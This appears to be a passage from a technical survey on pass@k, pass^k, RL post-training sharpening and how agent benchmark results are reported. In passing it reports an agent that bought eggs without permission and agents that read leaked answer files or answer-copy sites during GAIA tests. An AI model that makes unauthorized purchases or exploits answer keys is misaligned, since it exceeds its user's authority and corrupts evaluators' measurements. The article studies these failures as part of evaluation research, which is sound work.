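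They also explain why a reward for right answers should improve reasoning. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model answers each question several times, and the training raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 20% of the responses to a question contain valid reasoning, and valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while invalid reasoning does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The average advantage is then (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about 1.5, for responses with valid reasoning and about −0.4 for those with invalid reasoning. Training therefore favors valid reasoning, although the reward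 depends only on the answer.

The same formula provides no signal when every response in a group is wrong, because every reward then equals the average. On a question with a success rate of 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Wen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming large groups with at least some variation in reward. Their theorem therefore explains how valid reasoning becomes more common once it appears, but not how a model would find a solution it almost never samples.

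The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues found that the base model had at least one valid solution for most of the few solved problems they checked. Wen and colleagues required the reasoning in each sample to be both accurate and complete, so a correct solution that skips steps may not count. Their judge could also favor the fuller explanations that trained models tend to write, although they checked some of its verdicts by hand. Dragoi and colleagues responded to large-k comparisons with another metric, Cover@τ, which counts only problems that a model solves reliably.

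Other replies concern the training itself. *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of pass@k, and it suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They also cite an experiment in which training raised pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems, where answers are hard to guess.

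*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings because the teacher supplies outside information, as in distillation. It shows that training that includes reinforcement learning does not always reduce pass@k.

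### Agent tasks before and after post-training

Agent tasks are a harder test for base models, whose training data contains little text showing a program calling tools over many steps. Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks, allowing up to 128 attempts per task. The models came from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and had 3 to 35 billion parameters.

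Post-trained models usually did better on a single attempt, but base models gained more from further attempts and overtook them in most cases. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model had these results over 128 attempts at each of 500 tasks:

| | Never solved | Solved sometimes | Always solved |
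|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4% | 87.6% | 0% |
| Post-trained model | 44.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |

Pass@128 therefore fell from 87.6% to 56.0%, while the share of tasks on which the model was completely consistent rose from 12.4% to 70.0%. Most of that consistency was consistent failure. (A task with no success in 128 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 2%, so some of the "never solved" tasks may be solvable with more attempts.)

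Larger models reached the crossover in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the smallest Gemma base model had not caught up after 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter one needed about three. A large base model can produce more of the right behaviors at least occasionally, so narrowing its distribution can remove more of them.

Oh and colleagues summarize the change as a "sharpening tax". They give each model a score between 0 and 1 by dividing A(K), the average number of failed attempts before a first success within the budget, by (K − 1) × (1 − pass@1). The tax is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's. With 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

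The tax can be positive even when post-training has not reduced the number of tasks a model can solve. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.5 on every task, and post-training raises it to 0.99, which increases pass@k at every k. With a budget of five attempts, the base model's score is 0.41 and the post-trained model's is 0.25, so the tax is 0.15. It is positive because the post-trained model fails few tasks at first and solves those on the next try. Pass@k curves are therefore better evidence of lost coverage than the number of positive taxes.

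Several features of the comparison favored the base models or make the cause uncertain. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a special prompt and a program that converted their text into tool calls. Together, these raised average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49% for the eight models they checked. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard setup, which was reasonable because the special prompt made them worse on average.

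Oh and colleagues also turned off thinking mode, in which some post-trained models write out long reasoning before acting, so that the base and post-trained models would use similar amounts of computation per attempt. Turning it on for two large models on one benchmark improved pass@k, but the base models still caught up at large k. Most people who use such models for difficult tasks would leave thinking on, so the main results probably overstate the disadvantage of post-trained models for these users.

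The developers of these models have not fully disclosed their training methods, which may combine supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows only the effect of the whole process, not the effect of any single step.

### Why failures become more consistent

A simple calculation shows how a more concentrated distribution can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k together. Suppose a model answers two questions. On the first, the right answer has a probability of 0.5, one wrong answer has 0.4 and others have 0.1. On the second, the right and wrong answers swap places, so the right one has 0.4. Post-training then sharpens both distributions as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would. (For this calculation, each answer is a single token, and the 0.1 belongs to one answer.)

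| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on both questions | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Success rate on the first question | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Success rate on the second question | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average pass@1 | 45% | 50% |
| Average pass@5 | 95% | 70% |

Agreement rises by the same amount on both questions, although the most common answer is right on one and wrong on the other. Both answers would seem more certain to a user who saw only the samples.

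Reinforcement learning is more selective than this, because it rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. On a training question like the second one, it should raise the right answer's probability above 0.4. But the model gets no such correction on new questions, or on training questions where every sampled answer is wrong.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives a theoretical reason why confidence could rise more generally. Before choosing each token, a model represents the context as a long list of numbers, or feature vector. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the feature vectors for different texts pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). One part of each training update depends directly on this similarity, so when a token earns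 a reward in one context, that part also raises the token's probability in similar contexts. The rewarded tokens come from the model's own samples, so they are mostly tokens to which it already gave high probability, and the distribution becomes more concentrated. Another part of the update depends on how the features change and can distinguish between contexts better, so the theory describes a tendency, not a fixed outcome.

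The agent results measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, not how often its answers agree. An agent that fails a task 128 times might buy the same wrong product each time or many different ones. Oh and colleagues' figures do not separate these cases. Low agreement can still warn the user if the failures vary, but identical failures produce high agreement and so give no warning.

### Training that preserves rare successes

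One way to limit the loss of coverage is to train on pass@k directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, shows what this changes. For a question with success rate p, the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Training on pass@k therefore updates the model in the same direction as training on pass@1, but multiplies the size of the update by this factor. For k = 8, the factor is 3.8 at a success rate of 0.1, 0.06 at 0.5 and less than one millionth at 0.9. The training concentrates on hard questions and gives almost no weight to those that the model already answers reliably.

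Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that ordinary training can reach the same result if it multiplies each question's rewards by a suitable factor. The proof assumes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The factor depends on the question's difficulty, which they estimate once from the starting model's samples. In experiments on math and programming, their method matched one that trains on groups of k samples, while using far fewer samples.

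Yu argues against pass@k as a training objective. When a model almost never succeeds, the factor is close to its maximum of k, but the model will probably not produce any correct sample to reward, and without one the factor has no effect. Both arguments are right, but they address different questions. Pass@k training can protect successes that appear in, say, one sample out of ten, but it can't teach the model to solve a problem whose solutions never appear during training.

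Oh and colleagues tried to make rare successes appear more often. During training, their method raises the sampling temperature on tasks the model usually fails and lowers it on tasks it usually solves. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the training algorithms PPO and GRPO in two simple games, Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) and FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes). The figures are averages over five training runs.

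| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO, adaptive temperature | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

Oh and colleagues ran this training themselves, so its results are better evidence about cause than their comparison of published models. Reinforcement learning alone raised pass@1 and lowered pass@128 in both games. Adaptive temperature raised both scores in every comparison, but pass@128 stayed below the starting model's.

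### Rewarding agreement

Training can also use agreement as a reward. In the simplest version, the model receives a reward for each answer that matches the most common one among its samples, so training needs no answer key.

In the earlier example of a calibrated model, the answers to each of 100 questions split 70–30, and the more common answer was right on 70 of the questions. If such training fully succeeded, the model would give the more common answer every time. Pass@1 would rise from 58% to 70%, which is what a majority vote scored before training. But agreement would be 1.0 on every question, including the 30 that the model gets wrong, so it would no longer say anything about correctness. Pass@k for large k would fall from almost 100% to 70%. (This assumes that training only sharpens the answers to each question and has no wider effect on the model's skills.)

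An answer key makes it possible to reward agreement only where it is deserved. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) give each correct sample extra reward for agreeing with the other samples, and each wrong sample extra reward for disagreeing with them:

reward for a correct sample = 1 + λ × (share of other samples that agree with it)

reward for a wrong sample = λ × (share of other samples that disagree with it)

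The weight λ increases during training. For Henry's ride, where six samples gave the correct answer of 25, three gave 40 and one gave 45, a weight of 1 leads to these rewards:

| Answer | Agrees with | Agreement part | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (right) | 5 of 9 others | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 40 (wrong) | 2 of 9 others | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 45 (wrong) | 0 of 9 others | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training would give both wrong answers the same reward, but here the repeated one earns less. Training should therefore make wrong answers less likely to match each other.

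The agreement part alone would be a poor objective, because it rewards the lone wrong answer of 45 more than a correct answer. When most samples are wrong, a model can get nearly the full reward from this part by giving a different wrong answer each time. Yu and colleagues found that training on this part alone could make agreement a better signal of correctness while accuracy stagnated or fell. They therefore add the reward for correctness and start with a low λ.

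They trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and drew eight samples per question. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and three other question sets. The table shows averages over all four.

| Model | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| | Correctness | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.767 |
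| | Correctness and agreement | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | None | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| | Correctness | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| | Correctness and agreement | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | None | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| | Correctness | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| | Correctness and agreement | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.805 |

The combined reward made agreement a much better sign of correctness for all three models. Accuracy was one or two points lower than with the ordinary reward for Llama and Qwen, and no lower for Mistral. Agreement also became a better sign of correctness on the three datasets not used in training, which suggests that the models learned more than which HotpotQA answers to repeat.

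The ordinary reward did little harm to average calibration in this experiment, although Yu and colleagues justify their method by the harm that reward does. Llama's calibration improved on HotpotQA and worsened on the other three test sets. A model can therefore seem better calibrated on test questions that resemble its training data but be worse calibrated on others.

The ECE values depend on how Yu and colleagues convert spread into confidence, which is e^(−H), where H is the semantic entropy in natural-logarithm units. For Henry's ride this gives a confidence of 0.41, while agreement is 0.6, so these ECE values can't be compared with those from studies that use agreement as the confidence. The AUROC does not have this problem, so its improvement is stronger evidence that spread became more informative.

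This reward cannot directly correct an error that the model repeats in every sample. If all eight samples give the same wrong answer, each earns zero for correctness and zero for disagreement. GRPO updates the model based on differences in reward within the group, so these samples do nothing to change the answer. The model can improve on such a question only through what it learns from other questions.

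## Repeated runs of agents and how results are reported

A customer-service agent that changes bookings or issues refunds usually gets one attempt per customer and has no answer key to check its work against. A company that deploys such an agent therefore needs to know how often it succeeds on every run of the same task, which pass@k does not measure.

### The benchmark behind pass^k

*τ-bench* introduced pass^k for this purpose. In its tasks, an agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. The original version had 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer all the required information. In one airline task, the agent must refuse to change a basic economy ticket and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

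Every run of a task starts from the same database and customer description. The runs differ because both models' messages vary, so pass^k on this benchmark also reflects variation in what the simulated customer writes.

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o could do some tasks reliably. The average chance that GPT-4o serves eight customers all correctly is about 25% if they make the same request, but about 2% if their requests are picked at random from the benchmark.

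### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In the largest study of agent reliability so far, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested agents based on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero for models that allow it.

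They calculated twelve measures of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** how much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** the calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence.
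- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months, and that agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. They point to the gap between pass@k and pass^k, which was substantial for every model.

Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. Expanding the square gives:

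(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

The average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is pass@2 − pass@1, so for true success rates:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass@2 − pass@1)

An agent that fails every task in every run therefore gets a perfect score. An agent with low accuracy is also guaranteed a fairly high score, because average consistency can't be lower than (2 × pass@1 − 1)². This minimum is 0.55 for an agent with 13% accuracy and 0.07 for one with 63% accuracy.

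The group publishes its results on a website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table combines figures from the tracker's GAIA page (*Benchmark*) and its pages on three models (*Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*). Calibration in the table is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
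| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and least accurate of the three, has the highest outcome consistency on GAIA, at 0.84. Three other agents also scored 0.84, but they mostly succeeded, with accuracies of 69% to 79%, while Claude 3 Haiku mostly failed.

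Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Small models could also be more consistent because they fail consistently, which is the explanation the paper gives for models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

### A measure that ignores consistent failure

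*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is the probability that two more runs of a task would succeed, given that a randomly chosen run succeeded. Tasks that the agent always fails add nothing to either figure, so they can't raise the ratio.

Applying the same idea to two runs reverses the GAIA ranking. The published consistency scores need a small correction, because an agent appears more consistent than it is when each task is run only a few times. With five runs, a task with a success rate of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Multiplying the distance from a perfect score by 5/4 removes this bias. GPT-5.5's distance of 0.40 becomes 0.50, and a quarter of that, 12.5 percentage points, is the gap between its pass@1 and pass@2. The same calculation gives 5 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

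| GAIA | pass^2 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 ÷ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8% | 13% | 18% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 63% | 75% | 0.80 |

When GPT-5.5 succeeds at a task, it has about an 80% chance of succeeding again. Claude 3 Haiku's chance is about 61%, although its outcome consistency is much higher.

The final version of the study also corrected the consistency formula. In the preprint, any task with mixed results scored zero, so the measure was just the share of tasks with the same outcome in every run. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs now scores 0.36 on that task. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post on the preprint, reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Those figures can't be compared with the tracker's current range of 0.55 to 0.87 to show progress.

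### Confidence, wording and leaked answers

Calibration improved much more clearly than consistency. After each task, the agent reviewed its own work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on τ-bench and from 0.19 to 0.12 on GAIA.

Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated or got worse in some recent models. The most accurate agent on GAIA solved 79% of the tasks but had an AUROC of 0.57, so its confidence distinguished its failures from its successes barely better than chance. The τ-bench figures are imprecise because the test has only 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 failed only about a fifth of its attempts.

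These results concern stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether agreement among the five runs would have predicted success better.

Repeating a task with identical instructions can also miss variation that real users would cause. When the group reworded each GAIA task in five ways, only one of the 15 agents kept all of its accuracy, and the worst kept 66%. Most agents coped better with failed tool calls than with new wording.

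Repeated runs can't detect a leaked answer key either, since an agent that finds the key will succeed every time. In the preprint's GAIA tests, agents could read a file that contained the correct answer, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The group closed these loopholes for the final version.

### What accompanies a published score

Few published scores come with as much detail as this study provides. The table below covers seven scores from 2026. Two are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, and one is from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's outside test of the model's hacking skills. Digital Applied (2026) and Agentpedia summarize the methods behind Anthropic's coding scores, while R&D World (2026) and Vellum reproduce other results for Anthropic models. A dash means the item does not appear beside the score, although a longer document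 may give it.

| Score | k | Runs per task | Sampling | How runs become one score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, SWE-bench Verified: 95.0% | 1 | 5 | default, maximum effort | average | – |
| Claude Mythos 5, BrowseComp: 93.3% | – | – | – | several agents work together | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, OSWorld 2.0: 41.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4: 98% | – | – | – | – | – |
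| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, evasion challenges: 52% | 1 | – | – | average | – |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench: 79.5% | 1 | 5 planned | temperature 0 where possible | average | ±1 standard error |

Anthropic's score on SWE-bench Verified is the best documented of the developers' figures here, but an average of five trials doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Of the 2,500 attempts (five on each of 500 issues), 5%, or 125, failed. If these failures fell on 125 different issues, the model solved every issue at least once and 75% of them every time. If they fell on just 25 issues, it solved 95% of the issues every time and never solved the rest. Anthropic could report which case is closer to the truth using the trials it has already run.

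OpenAI's two scores are the hardest to interpret. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar games, with the 63% found by the benchmark's own evaluators. Random variation between runs can't explain a gap this large, but a different test setup could. A reader who sees only the higher score can't tell what it depends on.

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52% on evasion challenges. The model could be succeeding about half the time on every challenge, or always on about half of them and never on the rest. More attempts would help an attacker only in the first case.

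The number of runs behind a result can be uncertain even when it is well documented. The tracker lists GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench as 79.5%, which doesn't fit the five runs in the study's protocol. Five runs of 26 tasks could give 79.2% or 80.0%, but nothing in between. Three runs would give 79.5% if 62 of the 78 attempts succeeded. The tracker's figures for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 also fit three runs. If GPT-5.5 ran each task three times, its outcome consistency of 0.83 means that it had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks.

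### Different methods in the same chart

Comparing two models is misleading when only one gets extra help. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts on the web. R&D World's table of BrowseComp results gives two scores for two of Anthropic's models and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
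| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% (setup not stated) | – |

If GPT-5.5's score comes from a single agent, it ties with Opus 4.8's single-agent score. Comparing it with Opus 4.8's multi-agent score instead gives Opus 4.8 a four-point lead. The table labels Anthropic's scores, so a careful reader can avoid comparing a single agent with several. Charts that compare one model's majority-vote score with another's single attempt have the same problem, although a majority vote combines separate samples, while these agents share a task.

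Digital Applied reports that Anthropic took its competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications. Even two single-attempt scores may therefore come from different settings, which can change results substantially. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, Anthropic's models scored about 11.5% at the lowest reasoning effort and 30.9% at the highest.

Choosing the setting after seeing the results adds another bias. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort, not maximum effort. If four effort levels are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about two points above the true value on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by reporting the scores at every level or by fixing the level in advance.

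Scores also depend on how success is defined. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with credit for partly completed tasks and 41.7% without it. Pass@k requires a clear criterion for success, and changing that criterion can change a score more than many extra attempts would.

### Intervals across runs and tasks

On the leaderboard *GAIA Benchmark*, also from Princeton, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores among an agent's runs, shown only for agents with more than one run. If run scores vary symmetrically around their long-run average, the range of two runs contains that average only 50% of the time, and the range of five runs about 94% of the time. The range also gets wider with more runs, whereas a real confidence interval gets narrower, and it leaves out the uncertainty from testing on these particular questions.

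*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a better method to compare two agents. It draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of each task together, and recalculates the difference in pass@1. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Keeping the runs together prevents three attempts at one task from counting as three separate tasks.

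The same paper gives the number of runs for each benchmark (three, two or one) and reports pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. It counts incomplete runs as failures, which matters because dropping runs that crashed or timed out can make an unreliable agent look dependable. Where the agents had only one run per task, these figures don't measure consistency.

### The dispute over pass@k

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), the engineer Marc Brooker argues that researchers should rarely use pass@k for agents and should justify it each time they do. He starts with a twenty-sided die on which only one number counts as success. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, although each roll has a 95% chance of failing. Almost any system with some chance of success looks good if k is large enough.

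Brooker adds that users don't judge agents this way. Someone who has to try ten times for one success will conclude that the agent doesn't work. Many jobs also have several steps that must all succeed, so the chance of failure grows with each step. Brooker considers pass^k a much better measure for such work. (It fits exactly only when the steps are equally hard. Otherwise the chance of success is the product of the steps' different success rates.)

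Pass@k is useful when answers are easy to check reliably. *τ-bench* describes it as a metric for tasks with good ways of checking, such as programming with unit tests, and offers pass^k for work that requires consistency. Five attempts by a cheap model solved more software issues than one attempt by GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. Formal proofs are an even clearer case because a computer can check them.

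*TopoCurate* (2026) makes a different argument, that pass@k indicates whether an agent has learned several ways to solve a task. This argument is weaker because an agent that always uses the same method, and carries it out correctly half the time, still has a pass@5 of 97%. Showing that an agent has learned several methods would require comparing its solutions.

Brooker accepts pass@k when the tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person has to wait through the failures. Both sides therefore agree that the value of pass@k depends on reliable checking, and they disagree mainly about how many agent tasks can be checked reliably.

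For pass@k to reflect how an agent would do in real use, failed attempts also have to be harmless. A benchmark restores the database before every run, but a real company can't do this after a wrong refund. τ-bench's shop policy allows only one change or cancellation per pending order, so pass@k on such tasks counts retries that the policy would forbid after a mistaken change. Rabanser and colleagues describe a real case in which OpenAI's Operator agent, asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without permission. Another attempt could find cheaper eggs, but it would not undo the purchase.

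### Matching the figure to the use

| Situation | Most useful figure | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One unattended attempt | pass@1 | The test tasks resemble the real ones |
| Retries until a check passes | pass@k, with k as the retry limit | The check is reliable and failures do no harm |
| The same task must succeed every time | pass^k, with k as the number of repetitions | Conditions stay the same between runs |
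| Someone may repeatedly attempt a harmful task | pass@k, with k as the attempts they could make | They can recognize a success |

Pass@1 gives the expected share of tasks that an agent completes in a single unattended attempt, but operators also need to know which tasks fail and how badly. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

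With retries, the verifier often matters more than k, because more attempts can't make up for tests that accept wrong programs. If the system has no verifier and chooses by majority vote, the relevant figure is the accuracy of the vote.

Tasks that must succeed every time need far higher success rates than most benchmarks can measure. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a task correctly 100 times in a row, compared with 90% for an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate on a task is at least 99.9% would take 2,995 runs without a failure.

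For dangerous capabilities, a low pass@1 can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 0.5% of attempts. A test with 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of producing no successes, but someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of at least one. The right k therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make rather than how many an evaluator usually runs.

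Pass@k can also overstate the danger. Someone with a thousand sets of laboratory instructions may have no practical way to find the correct one, whereas an attacker who breaks into a computer knows immediately that the attempt worked. Even then, failed attacks can alert the defenders, who may block further attempts.

The same calculation applies to harmful behavior that an agent rarely shows, since a widely used model may carry out millions of tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." Zero failures in 1,000 test runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million runs, even if the test conditions match real use.

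### What a report of pass@k has to state

- **Attempts:** the value of k, the number of runs per task, and the formula for estimating pass@k from them.
- **Tasks:** how many there are, how often random guessing would succeed, and whether crashed or incomplete runs count as failures.
- **Success:** what counts as a success, who or what checks it, and how often that check is wrong.
- **Selection:** whether the score assumes that someone can pick out a correct attempt, and how a real user would do so.
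- **Settings:** the model version, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and prompt, and whether anyone chose them after seeing the results.
- **Consistency:** pass@1 from the same runs and, ideally, the number of successes on each task, from which readers can calculate pass^k.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval that treats all runs of one task as a group.
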